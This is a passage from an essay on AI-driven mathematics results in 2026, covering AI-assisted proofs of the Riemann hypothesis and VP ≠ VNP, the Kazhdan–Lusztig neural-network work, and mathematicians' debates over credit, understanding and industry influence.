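The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, would establish how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, an August 2026 essay on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's blog, mentioned an attempt by Claude to prove it. On November 20 Alpöge released a proof that he and Claude had found. A person contributed more to this proof than in October. Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude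 and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a question, open since the late 1970s, about how much computation some problems require. The determinant of a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d is ad − bc. The permanent of a table of any size uses the same formula as the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus, which here gives ad + bc. Terms in a determinant cancel, and this gives computers a shortcut for large tables. VP ≠ VNP means that the number of additions and multiplications the permanent requires grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size, so it has no such shortcut. Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), called this "for now, the most important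 computational complexity result of the year". A related and more famous question, P versus NP, was still open in early December.

### Lipton and Regan's two tests

The bloggers Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan were watching for two signs. They wanted to see the new algorithmic idea in a paper at the conference Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science, and in *Independence Day 2046?* they also asked whether AI had upended proof as "a human social process". They conceded that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, might be one impressive example in the article, but the rest left them "underwhelmed".

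The best candidate for a new algorithmic idea is from cryptography. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers, and HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. The attack is an algorithm that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, and experts had not found it in two years of looking for weaknesses. One researcher worked with Claude Mythos Preview for 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. Some of the prompts that Willison quotes were encouragement, such as "we are not looking for low hanging fruit".

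That passes Lipton and Regan's test in spirit. Acceptance at a conference or journal is harder to score. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) made a similar prediction in January, that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By August the prediction looked plainly wrong, but the case proved "a bit more ambiguous" on closer inspection.

Lipton had long thought about proof as a social process. In 1979 he, Richard De Millo and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading its proof, explaining it to one another and using it in their own work. They doubted that formal verification could replace this process, since nobody would want to read the output. The first version of the Riemann proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the day after its release. This required other people to check the proof on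 their computers, but not to understand it. The social process is clearly no longer the only way to decide whether a theorem is true.

It still has its other purposes, and the rules for STOC 2027, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, are meant to protect them. The program committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers, the submissions are public and carry their names, and each one needs a video of an author explaining the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. In November the public list had 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

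The video requirement gives the committee evidence that a person understands the paper, which it could once more or less take for granted. If it only wanted to know whether a theorem was true, it could ask for Lean code. Some theory faculty want a similar check in hiring. According to Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), they want committees to consider no more than three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward and to test how well the candidate understands them. People wouldn't write emergency rules if the social process were working as before, so Lipton and Regan's second sign has appeared too.

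### Was Szegedy right?

The forecast came true as Roberts's article worded it. It was about solving problems, and by the end of November 2026 AI systems had solved several that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, or in one case for 167 years. The four best-known results are in discrete geometry, algebra, number theory and complexity theory, so the success was not limited to one specialty.

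Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof is a reason to hesitate, because a system that needs an expert's guidance has not matched the expert on its own. The October manuscripts are the best evidence against this objection, since most of the problems got one prompt and no guidance. These were open problems, and a mathematician who made progress on 372 of them would have had an extraordinary career, so the result is impressive even with failures on ten out of every eleven.

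*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* took the opposite view in August, that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". That was reasonable then and may still be for a mathematician's job as a whole, but about three months later it no longer held for solving problems.

If the bet's deadline was the start of June, Szegedy would probably have lost, by less than six months. The main evidence by that date was the Olympiad medals and the unit distance result, which are not enough to call AI superhuman at mathematics. His broader 2019 claim, that machines would surpass people in general reasoning by 2029, is still open and doesn't depend on mathematics alone.

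### Choosing the problems

Josh Bernoff, a writer who had trained as a mathematician at MIT, argued in *Why AI won't replace mathematicians* (2023) that Roberts's article mistakenly treats mathematics as the manipulation of symbols. He remembered a professor who would stop mid-proof, walk to a second blackboard that he called the "intuition board", and draw what was going on. In Bernoff's view, the creative work is to define fruitful concepts, find new questions and see where they lead. He doubted that an AI would "ever do it at a useful level", and concluded that mathematicians' jobs were safe.

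None of the 2026 results refutes the main part of Bernoff's claim. Erdős posed the unit distance problem, Riemann his hypothesis, and people compiled the list of 4,000. But Bernoff's list of creative questions includes whether there is a different way to prove something, and there he was too confident, because a proof that generations of experts missed must contain an idea they didn't have.

Harris's newsletter, Silicon Reckoner, had offered a harder challenge from the Paris mathematician Jean-Michel Kantor, who asked whether a computer could come up with the idea of the Poincaré conjecture, rather than its proof. The conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in the early 2000s, gives a simple test for whether a three-dimensional space is topologically equivalent to a sphere. Poincaré reached the question over years of work on the classification of shapes, and Silicon Reckoner cites the view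 of Poincaré's translator that his serious mistakes were "a key stimulus" to his thinking. A list of open problems would include only the final question and none of the work that led to it.

Some people at the AI companies agree that this is a gap. "These models don't have broader agendas," Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post (2026) in June, a month after his company's model had disproved Erdős's conjecture. He meant that the model doesn't solve problems as part of a larger program, as a mathematician does. In the same article, Rodrigo Ochigame, who helped write the Leiden Declaration urging caution about AI in mathematics, expected mathematicians to spend more of their time setting directions, creating definitions and judging which ideas matter.

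Szegedy had predicted nearly the same thing. In his 2019 paper, he expected the mathematician's role to move "from puzzle solving towards posing interesting questions" and giving the system high-level direction. He also admitted that nobody knew how to guide a search automatically toward interesting theorems. Bernoff was therefore arguing against a claim Szegedy hadn't made, though readers could hardly have known that from Roberts's one-paragraph summary.

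By October 2026 Szegedy was less willing to leave this work to people. In an essay that 新智元 summarizes, he compares mathematicians to explorers climbing rocks in a roadless jungle and AI to an airplane that has begun to land on top of the rocks. The airplane is still primitive, comparable to the Wright brothers' at the time of their 12-second first flight. He thinks that anyone who builds an identity on what AI can't do, such as posing conjectures or building theories, is relying on the limits of last spring's models. Yet he still leaves it to people to choose which areas to explore, direct the AI systems and explain the findings to everyone else, and he expects universities to reward these skills.

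## An unexplained neural network and the worries about understanding and industry

Geordie Williamson told Roberts that a simple neural network had predicted a quantity he cared about "ridiculously accurately", and that neither he nor anyone at DeepMind could work out why. Roberts did not name the quantity, but it was almost certainly the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) describes his project with DeepMind on that polynomial.

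### What the network predicted

The Bruhat graph of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 has a dot for each order in which they can be written. An arrow joins two dots if swapping two numbers turns one ordering into the other, and it points to the ordering with fewer pairs out of order. If paths of arrows lead from one ordering to another, the dots and arrows on those paths form a graph of their own. In 1979 David Kazhdan and George Lusztig attached a polynomial, such as 1 + q, to every such pair of orderings. The polynomials matter in representation theory, the study of symmetry, but they are cumbersome to work out because calculating one can require many of the others.

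In the 1980s Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently conjectured that the shape of the diagram, without the labels on its dots, determines the polynomial. Blundell, Buesing and colleagues (2021) give a small example in *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials*. The paths from 2301 down to 0213 and those from 3120 down to 1032 make diagrams of the same shape, and both have the polynomial 1 + q. Nobody knew a general way to calculate the polynomial from the shape.

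The DeepMind team trained a network to predict the polynomial's coefficients, using about 24,000 diagrams and setting aside a fifth of them for testing. Diagrams for orderings of nine numbers can have up to 362,880 dots, so people find it hard to develop a feel for them. Davis (2021) reports in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* that the first version was 63% to 98% accurate, depending on the coefficient. The team then used earlier research to choose a part of each diagram and gave the network only that part, which raised the accuracy to between 95.6% and 99%. "Ridiculously accurately" is a fair description of the second version, though it relied on experts to choose its input.

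### From a prediction to a formula

To find which parts of a diagram mattered, the team next calculated how much the network's error would change if they slightly altered the input at each dot. They kept the 1% of dots with the largest effect and looked at the arrows between them. Swaps involving the smallest or largest number were more common among these arrows than in the diagrams as a whole, and swaps of consecutive numbers were less common. This surprised the team because the network had never received the labels that distinguish one kind of swap from another.

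The clue led them to split each diagram in two. One part contains the orderings in which 0 has the same position as in the ordering at the bottom of the diagram. The arrows coming into this part from the rest form hypercubes, the higher-dimensional relatives of squares and cubes. Williamson and his colleagues proved a formula that calculates the polynomial from the two parts. In the slides for a 2026 lecture, *Can AI help us discover interesting mathematics?*, Williamson estimates that it took two weeks to train the network, two months to inspect it and seven months to get from there to the formula.

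The formula doesn't settle the conjecture from the 1980s, because finding the 0s requires the labels. But there are usually other ways to split a diagram that produce hypercubes and depend only on its shape. The formula gave the right answer for every such split the team tried, across about three million diagrams for orderings of up to seven numbers and more than 130,000 larger ones. They conjectured that it always does. If they are right, the older conjecture is true for orderings of any length.

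Roberts reports that nobody could explain the network, but she doesn't mention that the attempt to explain it had produced a theorem and a promising conjecture a year and a half earlier. Williamson's remark was still accurate, because the team had found out which inputs affected the predictions but not how the network turned them into a polynomial.

Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought that even the phrase "guiding human intuition" in the *Nature* paper's title gave the network too much credit. He wrote that no teacher builds a student's intuition by reporting that a pattern holds in some percentage of a million examples, mostly because of features A, B and C. People had designed the network around what they already knew, chosen the experiments and proved the theorem. But he accepted that the network had drawn attention to swaps nobody had expected to matter. That division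 of credit seems right, and it makes the story less mysterious than the Times's version.

Other mathematicians took up the idea. *Combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig R-polynomials of elementary intervals* (2023) adapted the hypercubes to prove a special case. In May 2026, Zannoni's *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* still listed the general conjecture as open and called the hypercube approach "very promising". Later that year, OpenAI's mathematics release included a manuscript titled *Combinatorial invariance of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials*, which specialists soon cited, for example in *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group* (2026). The title suggests a complete proof, though the release also contained partial results.

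### Reasoning and the black box

Williamson also told Roberts that mathematics is a litmus test for machine learning, and that reasoning is machine learning's crucial unsolved problem. His survey from that spring, *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023), illustrates the difficulty with the task of determining whether a string of ten 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. A neural network trained on only a tenth of the 1,024 possible strings won't reliably get the rest right. Changing any one digit reverses the answer, whereas neural networks do best on tasks like recognizing a photograph, where a small change to the input shouldn't change the answer.

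The survey by design does not cover large language models, which Williamson called "the elephant in the room". His claim about reasoning is now out of date because of them. By any test a mathematician would have set in 2023, a model that can disprove Erdős's unit distance conjecture can reason about mathematics. His litmus test has held up better, since AI companies now use mathematics in much the way he described.

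It is still unclear why language models can reason. In Harris's *Mathematics is not rational, really!* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Chow asks why nobody is surprised that they can do mathematics, when they learn mainly from ordinary text and nobody rewards them for being logical. Tony Feng, who has worked extensively with the leading models, told Harris that the ability does, to a first approximation, come from "statistical pattern matching at huge scale". Claude gave a philosopher a different answer, citing a published account of a Chinese company training its model on problems with automatically checkable answers. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because companies keep their training methods secret, whereas Williamson could at least inspect his network.

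Williamson's third claim was that tech industry culture provides little motive to open the black box. But DeepMind's researchers spent months helping him try, and AI companies also study the insides of their language models, partly to catch dangerous behavior. In December 2026, however, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that his team was shifting its focus from complete explanations to safety tools that could be useful within 18 months. Williamson underestimated the companies' motives for studying their models, but he was closer to right that they have little motive to seek the full explanation a mathematician would want.

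### For us or to us

Jordan Ellenberg told Roberts that the question is what machines can do for us, not what they will do to us. He has since helped to provide an answer through a project, described by Williamson, to find the largest hypercube inside a Bruhat graph. The project used AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which a language model writes short computer programs and keeps improving the best ones. Overnight it produced a program that built surprisingly large hypercubes. Ellenberg noticed that the construction had a simple description whenever the number of items was a power of two, and he, Williamson and four others turned it into a theorem. People can read a program, which makes it a far better starting point than a network's millions of adjustable numbers. Williamson warned that this was the only case he knew of in which AlphaEvolve had found a solution that worked for every size.

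Williamson's lecture included a second example that, like his own, began with a surprisingly accurate prediction. Number theorists had found that a simple statistical method could predict the rank of an elliptic curve, which measures how plentiful fractional solutions are for a certain kind of equation. When they tried to understand why, they discovered that averages taken over many curves rise and fall in waves, which they named murmurations after the movements of starling flocks. Williamson said that people could have noticed the waves decades earlier but had not looked.

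Akshay Venkatesh was more guarded than Ellenberg and asked mathematicians to be mindful about how they use the technology. He had already considered its effects in a 2021 essay, which Woit's *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* (2022) quotes. In it, he imagined a machine called Alephzero that teaches itself school and college mathematics, works through every exercise in a series of graduate textbooks, and is released to the world the next morning. He asked what would happen to mathematics over the following decade.

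When Woit, who teaches at Columbia, asked colleagues about such discussions, they most often wondered why the people involved weren't proving theorems instead. Terence Tao was evidently right about the taboo he mentioned to Roberts, but it had gone by July 2026. That month, at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, Tao gave a public lecture on AI and joined Williamson on a panel about it that Emily Riehl moderated.

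Venkatesh was wrong about who would control the machines. In his story, mathematicians download copies of Alephzero and run them on their own computers. In 2026 the strongest models belong to a few companies, which decide who may use them and on what terms. This makes the question "What can machines do for us?" harder to answer, and it is close to what worried Michael Harris.

### Harris and the industry

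Harris told Roberts that the values of mathematics might conflict with those of the technology and defense industries. His example, the Booz Allen Hamilton speaker whose session covered open-source alternatives, was weak. *Knowledge Collapse*, his June 2026 essay in Boston Review, has better examples. One is an email to his department that offered mathematicians $185 to $400 an hour to help train an AI model. Harris points out that the results would belong to the firm paying for them, whose name the mathematicians would presumably never learn. He calls mathematics a "gift economy", in which a result doesn't count until everyone is free to use it.

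In his view, the companies pursue the Riemann hypothesis as a trophy. Computers had already checked it far enough for any commercial purpose, but a proof would bring attention, which brings investment. He supports this with a warning from Williamson's January lecture in Washington that AI labs and governments "are not primarily motivated by intellectual curiosity". The quotation is accurate but one-sided, because Williamson opened the lecture by calling it a mistake to react only with "ignorance and fear" and urged mathematicians to engage in his closing summary.

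Companies' secrecy does more damage than their motives, which don't affect whether a proof is true. Rodrigo Ochigame complained to Roberts in the New York Times article *As A.I. Makes Strides in Mathematics, Mathematicians Urge Caution* (2026) that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the prompts, training data or computing behind its latest proof. Without these details, outsiders can check the theorem but can't judge how much of the work the AI did.

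### The Leiden Declaration

Harris and Ochigame helped write the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which was published in early June 2026 and grew out of a workshop in the Netherlands the previous September. Harris describes it as the first code of ethics for AI and mathematics. It warns that companies may favor research questions because AI can handle them, regardless of their deeper significance, which would put mathematicians who don't use AI at a disadvantage. The drafters had to compromise on what to ask of the industry. They agreed completely on a clause against helping to develop technology for warfare, oppression or mass surveillance, so the concern that Harris had illustrated poorly in 2023 was widely shared among them.

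More than 3,300 people had signed by the end of July, according to *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, and the International Mathematical Union and Tao endorsed it. Nobody had signed as an employee of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Amazon.

The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Thomas Hales held back because the Declaration reserves credit and responsibility for humans. Both cited the unit distance result as a theorem whose rightful author is an AI. Gowers imagines a future system that finds its own problems in the literature, solves them and formalizes the solutions, which raises the question of what a person could still take credit for.

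Harris replies that an author must intend to be one. He writes that if a pile of blocks fell and happened to spell out a proof, the blocks would not be its author. On responsibility, he notes that no court considered blaming the tank for the deadly gas leak at Bhopal.

Gowers has the better argument about credit, because naming a person who contributed no ideas would mislead readers. OpenAI has made the same point. But Harris is more convincing about responsibility. When three of OpenAI's October manuscripts turned out to contain an error, it was the company that had to withdraw them. A paper could credit the AI for the proof and name a person who answers for it, but the Declaration's wording doesn't allow this.

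### Proofs that do not explain

*Knowledge Collapse* also describes a nightmare that Harris says many mathematicians share, in which a million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis marks "the defeat of human understanding". Five months later, Alpöge and Claude's proof appeared. It was 17 times as long as the imagined one and probably contained more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Cutts (2026) reports in *AI is turning math into a science* that there was also a 250,000-page prose draft, which Alpöge thought was "slop" and decided not to post. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

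Mathematicians had a similar argument in 1976 about the four-color theorem. Few doubted the result, but the British mathematician Frank Bonsall objected that nobody could understand a proof if part of it was "hidden away in a box". Harris explains why this matters using Gowers's principle that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. Mathematicians want to know why the primes don't follow some hidden pattern, just as they would want to know why if they did, and they can't learn the reason from a proof that nobody can follow.

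De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that something people can't share and understand isn't a proof at all. This goes too far. The triumph is incomplete without understanding, but many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and these no longer depend on an assumption, whether or not anyone understands the proof. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, makes a more careful case for understanding. He calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work and human understanding its product, so AI has so far taken over only the part that is easy to count.

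In his Philadelphia lecture, Tao offered a practical response. He argued that mathematicians should give less prestige to being the first to prove something and more to what he calls "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result, refereeing it and eventually finding "its right proof rather than its first proof". He had already begun doing this himself, publishing a blog post with "digestion" in its title within weeks of the discovery of the Jacobian counterexample. The counterexample was manageable to digest because it is a short list of formulas. People can also learn from the disproof of the unit distance conjecture because, as *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* explains, it applies ideas from algebraic number theory to a problem in geometry. Still, Tao acknowledged in an October interview about the end of mathematics' heroic age that "some things are being lost".

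The Riemann proof is a much harder test of his approach, but it has already become shorter. On November 25, the day after The Register published Buzzard's remark, a version with 76,000 lines appeared. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports that computer checks confirmed this version too. The new version is less than a tenth as long as the proof in Harris's nightmare. Line counts are a crude guide to difficulty, but the 145-page paper that Armstrong formalized took more than three times as many lines, so the new version may well contain a proof of readable length, though someone still has to extract it.
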